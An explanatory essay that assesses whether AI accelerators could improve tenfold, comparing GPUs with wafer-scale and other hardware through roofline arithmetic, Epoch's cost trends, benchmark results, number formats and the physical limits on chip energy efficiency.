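# Whether tenfold gains in AI hardware are plausible, and what they would do to AI scaling

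## What would count as a tenfold gain in AI hardware?

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks faster and with less energy than a general-purpose chip. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chiefly Nvidia's, dominate the market, though Google, Amazon and others design their own accelerators. In 2024 several companies offered more unusual hardware: a processor as large as a whole silicon wafer, links that carry data between chips as light, and memory chips that compute. These companies promised gains of ten times or more. Such a promise means little unless it specifies what improves tenfold, because the same machine can be thousands of times better than a GPU on one measure and much worse on another.

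### The work an accelerator does

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Running it means multiplying large matrices of weights by numbers that represent tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it generates. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses this rule to estimate costs. One such operation, on numbers with a fractional part, is a FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs it performs each second.

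*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes Google's accelerator as a core that multiplies matrices, attached to a stack of fast memory. The description fits a GPU nearly as well. The stack is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. The processor itself also contains SRAM, which is much faster but takes so much area per bit that an ordinary chip holds little of it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives figures for both. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, reads its 80 gigabytes of HBM at 3.35 terabytes per second. A chip from the startup Groq, which has no HBM, reads its SRAM at about 80 terabytes per second but holds only 230 megabytes.

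Accelerators are used for training and inference. During training, the model processes enormous amounts of text over weeks, many thousands of tokens at a time, while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it has two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

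*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) observes that arithmetic often limits the speed of prefill, which resembles training, while memory limits decode. Decode needs more memory traffic because the chip must fetch each weight again for every new token, whereas in prefill it fetches the weight once and applies it to every token of the prompt. For the open-weight model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) puts the bytes moved per FLOP roughly 100 times higher in decode than in prefill.

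Operators reduce this problem by decoding many users' sequences together in a batch. The sequences share each reading of the weights, so the cost per token falls roughly in proportion to the batch size. But each sequence needs its own key-value cache, the intermediate results that prefill stores for its prompt and that the chip rereads at every step of decode. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 16 gigabytes of weights. Patel and Singh calculate that its cache takes 0.54 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens and 17 gigabytes at 128,000.

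### Roofline: when arithmetic limits speed and when memory does

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs per byte it moves to or from memory. It enters a simple formula, the roofline, which OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* gives in this form:

speed = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, lists the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Dividing that by the chip's memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second gives about 295 FLOP per byte. Any task that does fewer FLOP per byte leaves part of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

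When Llama 3 8B runs on one H100, prefill for a 2,000-token prompt takes 2 × 8 billion × 2,000, or 32 trillion, FLOP. The chip reads the 16 billion bytes of weights once, so the intensity is 2,000 FLOP per byte. Bandwidth times intensity is 6,700 trillion FLOP/s, far above the chip's peak compute rate, so the peak rate is the limit. Prefill therefore takes about 32 milliseconds.

Now decode, for a single user. One token needs 16 billion FLOP and a fresh reading of all 16 billion bytes, an intensity of 1. The limit is 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of one per cent of the peak. Each token takes 4.8 milliseconds, and the user gets about 209 tokens per second. (Both results are ceilings. They leave out the cache and the losses of real software.)

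Making the arithmetic ten times faster without changing the memory would speed up prefill by only 6.8 times, because memory bandwidth would then become the limit. Decode would not speed up at all, since bandwidth already limits it. Increasing bandwidth tenfold instead would raise decode to about 2,090 tokens per second and leave prefill unchanged.

Cost and speed also depend on batch size. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) derives the batch size at which reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic. It equals pC/(2B), where p is the bytes per parameter, C the peak FLOP/s and B the bandwidth. In this example, that is 295 sequences. Adding sequences lowers the cost per token without slowing responses until the batch reaches this size, after which it slows every response without saving money.

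In practice the caches tend to fill the memory first. With 4,000 tokens of text per user, an H100 has room for the weights and about 119 caches. Each step then reads all 80 gigabytes and takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets 42 tokens per second, compared with 209 for a lone user, while the whole chip produces about 5,000. At Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour, a million tokens cost 11 cents in the full batch and $2.66 for the lone user, a 24-fold difference on the same chip.

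### Which quantity grows tenfold

Chip makers tend to lead with peak FLOP/s per chip. FLOP/s per dollar (price-performance) and FLOP per joule (energy efficiency) are more useful to buyers, since anyone can get ten times the peak FLOP/s by buying ten chips. Memory bandwidth matters separately because it often limits decode, the stage in which a model generates tokens. Buyers can work out all of these from a chip's specification sheet and price. Two other measures require running a model. Tokens per second for one user determines how long a person or program waits, and total tokens per dollar or per megawatt determines how much output a given budget of money or power provides.

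The WSE-3, a wafer-sized processor that Cerebras (2024) announced in March 2024, shows how far these measures can diverge. Cerebras gave its peak as 125 petaflops (125 thousand trillion FLOP/s), and Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras launches 900,000-core 125 PetaFLOPS wafer-scale processor for AI* equated that with about 62 H100s. This is a "sparse" figure, meaning that it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Patel and Singh note that Cerebras has disclosed no ordinary ("dense") figure, so the comparison below uses the H100's sparse peak as well. The power comparison favours the GPU because it sets 700 watts for the H100 alone against about 23 kilowatts for the whole Cerebras system.

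| Quantity | H100 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, sparse | 1.98 petaflops | 125 petaflops | 63 times |
| Peak FLOP per joule, sparse | 2.8 trillion | 5.4 trillion | 1.9 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 6,300 times |
| Memory bandwidth per watt | 4.8 GB/s | 910 GB/s | 190 times |
| Main memory (HBM or SRAM) | 80 GB | 44 GB | 0.55 times |
| Main memory per kilowatt | 114 GB | 1.9 GB | 0.02 times |

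The 63-fold lead per chip falls to less than twofold per joule, and to about 1.2-fold per joule against Nvidia's later B200. The lead in memory bandwidth is enormous, but it comes with less memory capacity.

How that trade affects the cost of tokens depends on how fast the user wants them. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) modelled several designs running Llama 3 70B on short texts. At the highest speeds per user, a wafer-scale machine produced at least ten times as many tokens per watt as a system with HBM. At low speeds, designs that rely on SRAM were nearly ten times less cost-effective, and with texts of 128,000 tokens they could not hold the model and its caches. The researchers work at Nvidia, which sells HBM systems, and they calculated these results rather than measuring them. Still, the results follow from the same roofline arithmetic, and both sides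 of an argument about wafers can correctly cite a factor of ten. Small changes in speed matter too, so a claim about efficiency means little without the speed per user. In the same model, a system with HBM produced nearly 30 times more tokens per watt when it slowed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second for each user.

### What companies claimed in 2024

Cerebras claimed that the WSE-3 delivers twice the performance of its predecessor at the same power and price. This claim is useful because it implies a twofold gain both per watt and per dollar.

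The larger numbers came from a public contest over tokens per second, which *Cerebras hopes planned IPO will supercharge its race against Nvidia* (Goldman, 2024) followed. Groq showed a chatbot running at 500 tokens per second in February 2024 and reached 800 in April. SambaNova, another chip startup, announced 1,000 in May. Cerebras claimed 1,800 in August and more than 2,000 in September, on one of Meta's Llama models. All these figures measure output speed and leave out cost. For example, Patel and Singh estimate that Groq needs about 576 chips in nine racks to run a model with 70 billion parameters. Each user then gets about 300 tokens per second, roughly ten times what an H100 provides.

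The claims made for optical interconnects were about moving data. Celestial AI offered its Photonic Fabric as a way to separate memory from processors while keeping bandwidth high and delay low, and Ayar Labs worked on replacing the electrical connections at the edge of the chip with optical ones. In 2025, Lightmatter followed with a device rated at 114 terabits per second. Memory that computes was no longer new in 2024. Samsung's version gives arithmetic units inside the memory 4.92 terabytes per second of bandwidth, four times that of the external interface, and SK Hynix rates its own at one trillion FLOP/s and one terabyte per second per chip. These figures all describe components, and a buyer cannot convert them into tokens per dollar without knowing the rest of the system.

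Hardware makers still mix measures of speed and efficiency. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* advertises that the company's 2026 system, the CS-4, produces output up to 30 times faster than GPUs and has up to ten times more throughput per watt than the CS-3, the system around the WSE-3. The first figure measures speed and the second compares the CS-4 only with its predecessor, so neither gives its efficiency relative to a GPU. Speed for a single user has its own market. OpenAI now offers its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware as a separate service tier, at up to 750 tokens per second, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026).

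### From a faster part to a faster system

Amdahl's law describes what happens when only part of a job speeds up. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, then

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If hardware does half the work ten times faster and the other half at the old speed, the whole job runs 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even an infinite gain on that half would only double the overall speed. If the tenfold gain covers 90 per cent of the work, the whole job runs about 5.3 times as fast.

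Decode on large systems can come close to the half-and-half case. Davies and colleagues consider Llama 3 405B, a model with 126 layers, running on 128 chips with HBM. The chips must combine their partial results three times per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each, which adds up to 0.57 milliseconds per token. The researchers calculate a speed of 776 tokens per second for short texts, or 1.29 milliseconds per token. Memory reads account for roughly the other 56 per cent of that time, so by Amdahl's law ten times the memory bandwidth would make the system about twice as fast. A larger gain would also require better links between chips.

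The law applies to energy as well as time, and Cerebras's own results are evidence of this. In November 2026 the company moved prefill for one production service to AMD GPUs and kept decode on its own machines. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports five times the throughput per megawatt, with no loss of generation speed. It also puts the wafer's memory bandwidth at 5,400 times that of a current Nvidia GPU. If decode used the same energy per answer before and after the change, prefill must have used at least four-fifths of the energy on the all-Cerebras system, since removing less than that could not yield a factor of five, and the GPUs must use less energy for the same work.

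Nvidia and Cerebras have since reached the same conclusion. On 1 December they announced a multiyear deal in which Nvidia racks handle prefill and Cerebras systems handle decode (Peddie, 2026, *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*). *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (GeekRadar, 2026) notes that the companies gave no efficiency figure for this pairing. It adds that the key-value cache must now cross a network, so a congested link can reduce the time saved.

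### The test for a tenfold gain

Ma and Patterson argue for judging hardware by its performance on realistic work, relative to its total cost of ownership and the power it draws. This seems the right standard for the growth of AI because money and electricity limit developers, and a chip that does ten times the work for ten times the cost and power eases neither limit. The comparison has to cover whole systems, including memory, networks and cooling, and both systems have to run the same model at the same precision, text length and speed per user.

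Accelerators already improve every year, so ordinary progress will eventually deliver a factor of ten. A tenfold gain should therefore count only if whole systems improve that much per dollar or per watt, and do so sooner than they would on the existing trend.

The WSE-3's equivalence to 62 H100s fails this test because it is a peak figure per chip. The tenfold gain advertised for the CS-4 is in the right unit, but its baseline is another Cerebras machine. The fivefold gain from adding AMD GPUs is the closest to the right kind of measurement, since Cerebras measured it per megawatt on a live service. But its baseline is also a Cerebras machine, and the gain came from giving the wafer less of the work.

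## How fast is AI hardware already improving?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and rises tenfold in about 5.8 years.

Suppose a startup promises ten times the performance per dollar of today's GPUs and delivers in three years. On the current trend, GPUs will be 3.3 times better by then, so the startup's lead will be about threefold.

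### How Epoch measures the trend

For each quarter, Epoch adds up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by their total price, so the best-selling chips affect the result most. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips, more than half of it on the GB300, a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell succeeded Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

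Epoch defines performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score at both lengths, so the trend mostly leaves out gains from using shorter numbers.

The prices cover only the chip, not the server, network or electricity, and the speeds come from specification sheets. Epoch has no data on Cerebras or Groq, so the baseline describes conventional accelerators.

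Performance per dollar grew unevenly, rising only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as Blackwell chips took over. These data cover only three years and one change of generation, but the rate over a longer period is similar. By Epoch's figures, the GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, an Nvidia GPU from 2016, which is also about 49 per cent a year over nine years.

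Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the 49 per cent figure in November. It also reports that training compute is growing fivefold a year. Better chips account for only a small part of that growth.

### Energy and memory

Energy efficiency has grown more slowly. Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years. That analysis predates Blackwell, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page still gives roughly the same rate.

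Memory bandwidth per chip rose from 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100 to 8 on Blackwell's B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The GB300 also has 8. Nvidia rated the older P100 at about 0.73, so bandwidth rose elevenfold in nine years, or about 30 per cent a year. The delay before data starts to arrive has not improved, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

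The time to a tenfold gain is ln(10)/ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate:

| Measure | Growth per year | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance per dollar | 49% (36–66%) | 5.8 (4.5–7.5) |
| Peak operations per joule | 40% | 6.8 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip, P100 to GB300 | about 30% | about 9 |

The total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped has grown much faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year according to Epoch AI's estimate, but mainly because companies bought more chips.

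### Where the gains came from

The GB300 has about 200 times the P100's performance and costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) attributes such gains to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and specialised design. Rahman doesn't say how much each contributed, but Nvidia's specifications allow a rough estimate.

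The GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100. It has 13.6 times as many transistors (208 billion, up from 15.3 billion), partly because transistors shrank and partly because it joins two dies in one package, each larger than the P100's single die. Each transistor also does about 15 times as much work. Power rose from 300 watts to 1,400, so performance per watt improved about 43 times.

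Much of the extra work per transistor comes from matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. Older GPUs issued instructions for individual multiplications and additions. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how Nvidia introduced matrix units with its Volta generation in 2017 and added supporting hardware in later generations. Hopper added a unit that moves blocks of data between HBM and SRAM, which relieved a bottleneck that the matrix units had exposed. Blackwell then relieved the bottleneck exposed by Hopper's addition, using a dedicated memory for partial sums.

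Some of these causes can continue. Nvidia can put four dies in a package instead of two, but cost and power would rise almost as much as performance, so the gain per dollar or per joule would be small. Shrinking transistors improves both measures, for as long as physics and manufacturing allow it. Moving matrix arithmetic onto dedicated circuits brought a large gain that designers can't repeat, and later refinements will probably bring smaller ones.

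### Shorter numbers

Chips have also gained speed by using fewer bits per number. Shorter numbers need less storage and less computation, and halving their length lets the same memory bandwidth carry twice as many. AI developers have gone from 16 bits to 8 and now to 4.

This change accounts for much of Blackwell's apparent lead. The distributor OpenZeka lists the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, at 13.5 petaflops with 4-bit numbers and 4.5 with 8-bit ones. The H100 reaches about 1 petaflop at 16 bits and 2 at 8 bits. The B300's peak performance at 4 bits is therefore nearly 14 times the H100's at 16 bits, but only 2.3 times the H100's when both use 8 bits. The B300 also draws twice the power, so at 8 bits its peak performance per watt is only about 14 per cent higher. Three years of growth at 40 per cent a year would have given a factor of 2.7.

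Epoch's trend has a smaller version of this problem. Epoch appears to rate the GB300 at 4 bits. The chip runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, so it scores 1.5 times higher at 4 bits than at 8. Refitting Epoch's quarterly figures with the GB300 rated at 8 bits lowers the trend from 49 per cent a year to about 40 per cent, at which rate a tenfold gain would take nearly seven years.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Chips compensate by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor, which restores some of the lost range. Two halvings took the number of bits from 16 to 4, and two more would leave a single bit. Even if models still worked with one-bit numbers, memory traffic would fall by at most another factor of four.

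Four bits seem to be enough for much of inference. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that DeepSeek R1, a large open-weight model, scored very slightly lower at 4 bits than at 8. However, their only test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that current models solve easily, and they warn that developers often tune compressed models to such tests. The loss might be larger on harder tasks.

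Training is more delicate because small errors can build up over many updates to the weights. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. It scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 for an 8-bit run. The researchers had to keep some layers at higher precision, and the model was far smaller than frontier models. The result makes 4-bit training look practical, but it also means that chip makers may soon exhaust the gains from lower precision in training as well.

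### Inference has improved faster than the specifications

InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests whole systems as they serve open-weight models. It compares the H100 with the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. By Epoch's measure, the GB300 offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. In the benchmark, each GPU in the rack produced about 20 times as many tokens as an H100 when every user received 40 tokens per second, and about 100 times as many when every user received 120 tokens per second, according to Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras*.

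The test conditions explain some of this gap. Patel and colleagues used a strong H100 baseline on DeepSeek R1. Its software ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs and used multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens and then checks them in one pass. But the H100 used 8-bit numbers, while the GB300 used 4-bit ones. When both used 8-bit numbers, the largest gap fell from 100 times to 65 times. Newer hardware also costs more to own and run. Per dollar of total cost, Blackwell's advantage over Hopper was 9.7 times at 40 tokens per second and 65 times at 116 tokens per second.

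Fast links between GPUs matter a great deal for DeepSeek R1, a "mixture of experts" model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Operators spread the experts over many GPUs, which must then exchange data throughout the calculation. H100s come in servers of eight, and each server is a scale-up domain, a group of GPUs with links fast enough for them to work almost as one. A server's 640 gigabytes of memory can't hold R1's weights, which take about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the H100s have to work across servers, over a much slower network. In the newer racks, 72 GPUs can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second each, about 18 times the speed of a typical network between servers.

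SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* comes close to isolating this effect. It compares a 72-GPU rack with eight-GPU servers that use the same chip generation, number format and software. The rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU at 125 tokens per second per user. But the size of this advantage is unstable. Three months earlier, in February 2026, Patel and colleagues had found an almost threefold advantage at 60 tokens per second and nearly none at 130.

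The 100-fold result includes factors of about 1.5 from the number format, perhaps 4.4 from the larger domain and 2.4 from memory bandwidth, which multiply to about 16. The remaining factor of six probably comes from the GB300's larger memory and from the H100 running near the top of its speed range, where it can serve only small batches. The effects overlap, so this split is only rough.

Adding memory can raise performance by more than it raises cost. Each GB300 has 50 per cent more memory than a GB200 and costs about 20 per cent more per hour. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* shows that the GB300 reached up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput on the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro model, because the extra memory allowed a more efficient arrangement of the model across GPUs.

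Software can also change the results on the same hardware. In one 4-bit test by Patel and colleagues, multi-token prediction cut the cost of a million tokens from 25 cents to under 6. Both sides of the H100 comparison used this technique, so it does not explain the gap between them. In other comparisons, less software tuning for older chips can explain part of the gap. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that developers had not concentrated on tuning Hopper's software for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. This is less of a concern for DeepSeek R1, because Patel and colleagues judged that Hopper's software was already close to what the hardware could do.

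AgentX is also a more realistic test, because it replays recorded coding-agent sessions with long texts and many turns. On the Qwen3.5 model, the B300 at 4 bits delivered 12 times the H100's performance per dollar. On another model, MiniMax M3, ordinary eight-GPU servers delivered more performance per dollar than large racks of the same generation.

Nvidia's own products have therefore achieved about a tenfold gain per dollar on some large models in roughly three years, partly by using numbers with fewer bits. A startup that promises ten times the H100's inference performance per dollar is offering what buyers can already get. Training has probably improved less, because it depends more on arithmetic and so its gains stay closer to those in the chips' specifications.

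Epoch now tracks this difference across the industry. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By this measure, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

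### Profit margins

Buyers can also get more for their money if chip makers accept less profit. Epoch's figures for the last quarter of 2025 show large differences between vendors:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Price that Epoch used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | Sale price |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | Amazon's procurement cost |
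| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | Google's procurement cost |

Nvidia's prices are not directly comparable with Google's and Amazon's, because Nvidia's include its profit, while the others are what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. At these prices, the TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. If Google sold the TPU v6e at a gross margin of 60 per cent, the two chips would offer the same performance per dollar. Trainium2 would match the GB300 at a margin of 47 per cent.

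Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at 75 per cent, so it charges four times what its products cost to make. If the GB300 has the same margin, it would score about 9.3 at cost, ahead of both rivals. This comparison favours Nvidia, since Google's cost still includes its partner's profit. Even so, Nvidia's margin is large enough to account for the whole gap in the table.

Nvidia's newer rivals seem to have some advantage in design. In tests published in November 2026, Chen and colleagues found that Amazon's Trainium3 beat every accelerator except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin in performance per dollar on a coding-agent workload, at all the speeds they compared. They attribute this partly to Amazon's cheap supply chain, but also found that Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth on small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot. OpenAI claims that its own chip delivers up to 1.9 times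 the throughput per kilowatt of a 1,400-watt Nvidia GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. That would be a substantial gain, but far less than tenfold.

Nvidia's profit margin gives challengers room to undercut it without better technology. A startup that sells at cost and offers four times a GPU's performance per dollar may only have matched Nvidia's production cost for the same performance, and Nvidia could respond by lowering its price. Buyers would still benefit, but such a price cut cannot recur every few years as improvements in the chips have.

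## How much room does physics leave?

Chips cannot keep improving forever, because physics sets a minimum on the energy each operation uses. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates this minimum for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors. Its central estimate is about 1/200 of what the H100 uses, which would leave room for two more tenfold gains, though manufacturers may not be able to achieve them.

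### Where a chip's energy goes

A wire and the transistors it controls act as a small capacitor. The chip charges it to represent a 1 and discharges it to represent a 0, and each time about ½CV² of energy turns into heat, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Transistors and wires each account for up to about half of a chip's losses, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026). Some current also leaks through transistors that are off, and data from outside the chip must travel along much longer wires.

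Ho and colleagues collected typical figures for energy use. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule, or 1,000 femtojoules (fJ), or a million attojoules (aJ).

| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| Leakage through one transistor in 100 picoseconds, about the time it takes to switch | about 1 aJ |
| Switching one logic gate | 100 aJ to 100 fJ |
| One 16-bit operation | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 fJ |
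| Sending one bit off the chip | 1–10 pJ |
| Reading one bit from DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM | about 5 pJ |

Reading a 16-bit weight from DRAM therefore takes 80 pJ, while the multiplication and addition that use it take 0.3 pJ. When a model decodes for a single user, fetching weights uses about 270 times as much energy as the arithmetic. The two amounts of energy become equal only in a batch of about 270 sequences.

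Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts if they leaked as much as older, flat transistors do. With FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised channel, the figure falls to about 0.01 watts. They therefore left leakage out of their limit and counted only transistors and wires.

### The minimum energy of an operation

Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic routinely erases information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from an output of 0.

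A working chip needs much more energy than this because heat makes bits flip at random. The probability of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. With a barrier of kT ln 2, the probability is one half, so the bit stores nothing. A barrier of 40 kT lowers it to about 4 in 10¹⁸. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each of its 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, that still means about 60 errors a second. At 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ, errors practically vanish, and Mamaluy and colleagues take this as the minimum for exact logic. They calculate that today's best transistors use 30–50 aJ per switch, about 100 times that minimum. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so they might run on less energy than exact logic needs.

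To count the switches in one operation, Ho and colleagues started from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers using 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. It needs 368 transistors, which they rounded down to 300 to allow for optimisation. Typically about a tenth of transistors switch in a given cycle, so the minimum is about 30 switches. Real chips also need control circuits, and they estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per operation as the multiplication requires. They therefore set the upper end at 3,000 switches.

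Each switch also charges at least one wire. The energy this takes per operation is

wire energy = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × V²

The researchers gave each input a range for the best chip that anyone could build:

| Input | Today | Best possible chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 30–50 aJ | 0.03–1 aJ |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | – | 30–3,000 |
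| Wire capacitance per metre | 200 picofarads | 20–200 picofarads |
| Wire length per switch | about 240 nm | 12.5–190 nm |
| Voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1–0.6 V |

The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 52 aJ per operation for transistors and 55 aJ for wires, which combined allow roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Their figure is lower because the larger of the two energies makes up most of each total. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

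To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy a multiplication needs grows with the square of the number's length in bits, so a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

### How much of the room chips have used

The same comparison for Nvidia's B300, a 1,400-watt GPU, uses its specified 4-bit and 8-bit speeds and an assumed 16-bit speed of half the 8-bit speed, the same ratio as the H100's.

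| Chip and number format | Operations per joule | Estimated limit | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 trillion | 290 trillion | 207 times |
| B300, 16-bit | 1.6 trillion | 290 trillion | about 180 times |
| B300, 8-bit | 3.2 trillion | 1,200 trillion | about 370 times |
| B300, 4-bit | 9.6 trillion | 4,700 trillion | about 490 times |

At equal precision, the B300 is only slightly closer than the H100 to the physical limit on energy efficiency. Even if the 1.9-fold gain per kilowatt that OpenAI claims for its own chip came entirely from more efficient arithmetic, there would still be room for about a 95-fold improvement at 16 bits.

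The room for improvement looks larger for shorter numbers because the limit is based on the assumption that halving a number's length cuts the energy to a quarter, while the B300 gains only a factor of three between 8 and 4 bits. Some of this extra room is probably out of reach, because halving a number's length only halves the energy needed to move it along a wire.

If the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least a tenfold gain remains at 16 bits. If chips keep improving at the recent rate of 40 per cent a year, they would reach the central estimate in about 15 years.

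However, the limit covers only arithmetic, not external memory. At 5 pJ per bit, reading the H100's HBM at full speed takes 134 watts. If the chip draws 700 watts during decode, eliminating all energy use except the memory's would cut the total only about fivefold. A tenfold gain in decode efficiency therefore also requires memory that uses less energy per bit, or fewer reads per token.

### What the process roadmaps promise

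The limit is an upper bound, and some of its inputs are far from anything manufacturers plan to build. Ho and colleagues found that wire capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. The industry's 2022 roadmap forecast no reduction over the following 15 years. It also forecast that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and that the voltage would fall to 0.6 volts. These values would reduce the energy needed to charge a wire by a factor of 1.7, while reaching the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges would require a reduction by a factor of about 130.

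Voltage matters most because the formula squares it. In theory, transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but leakage makes about 0.2 volts the most efficient setting in some circuits. Another analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, because transistors need extra voltage to deliver enough current. If that is right, lowering the voltage can cut energy use by only about another factor of two.

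Manufacturers' nearer-term plans are also modest. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and many others, calls its current leading process N2. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) and TSMC (2026) give these figures for its successors:

| Process | Compared with | Power at the same speed | Density | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P, a version of N2 | 15–20% lower | 1.07–1.10 times | 2027 |
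| N2U | N2P | 8–10% lower | 1.02–1.03 times (logic) | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 25–30% lower | 1.2 times | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | no figure | about 1.06 times | 2029 |

A14, the largest step, comes about three years after N2 and cuts power by 30 per cent, which means 1.43 times as many operations per joule. Repeating that gain every three years would give a factor of 3.3 in a decade. TSMC plans a new data-centre process every two years, and if each one brought the full 1.43-fold gain, the total would be about sixfold. Density would rise only 1.8 to 2.5 times, partly because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking.

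IBM's research suggests a similar pace. In June 2026, the company announced a "0.7-nanometre" technology that stacks transistors vertically (IBM, 2026). *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that the technology is nearly twice as dense as IBM's 2021 technology and up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient, and that it could reach the market in about five years. Two such steps, each taking five years, would make chips up to 2.9 times as efficient.

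Manufacturing alone is therefore unlikely to deliver a tenfold gain per joule within a decade. At TSMC's rate of improvement, 3.3-fold per decade, chip designers would need to contribute another factor of three. To reach tenfold in 6.8 years, the pace of the recent trend, they would need to contribute a factor of about 4.4, and they have little more to gain from matrix units and shorter numbers.

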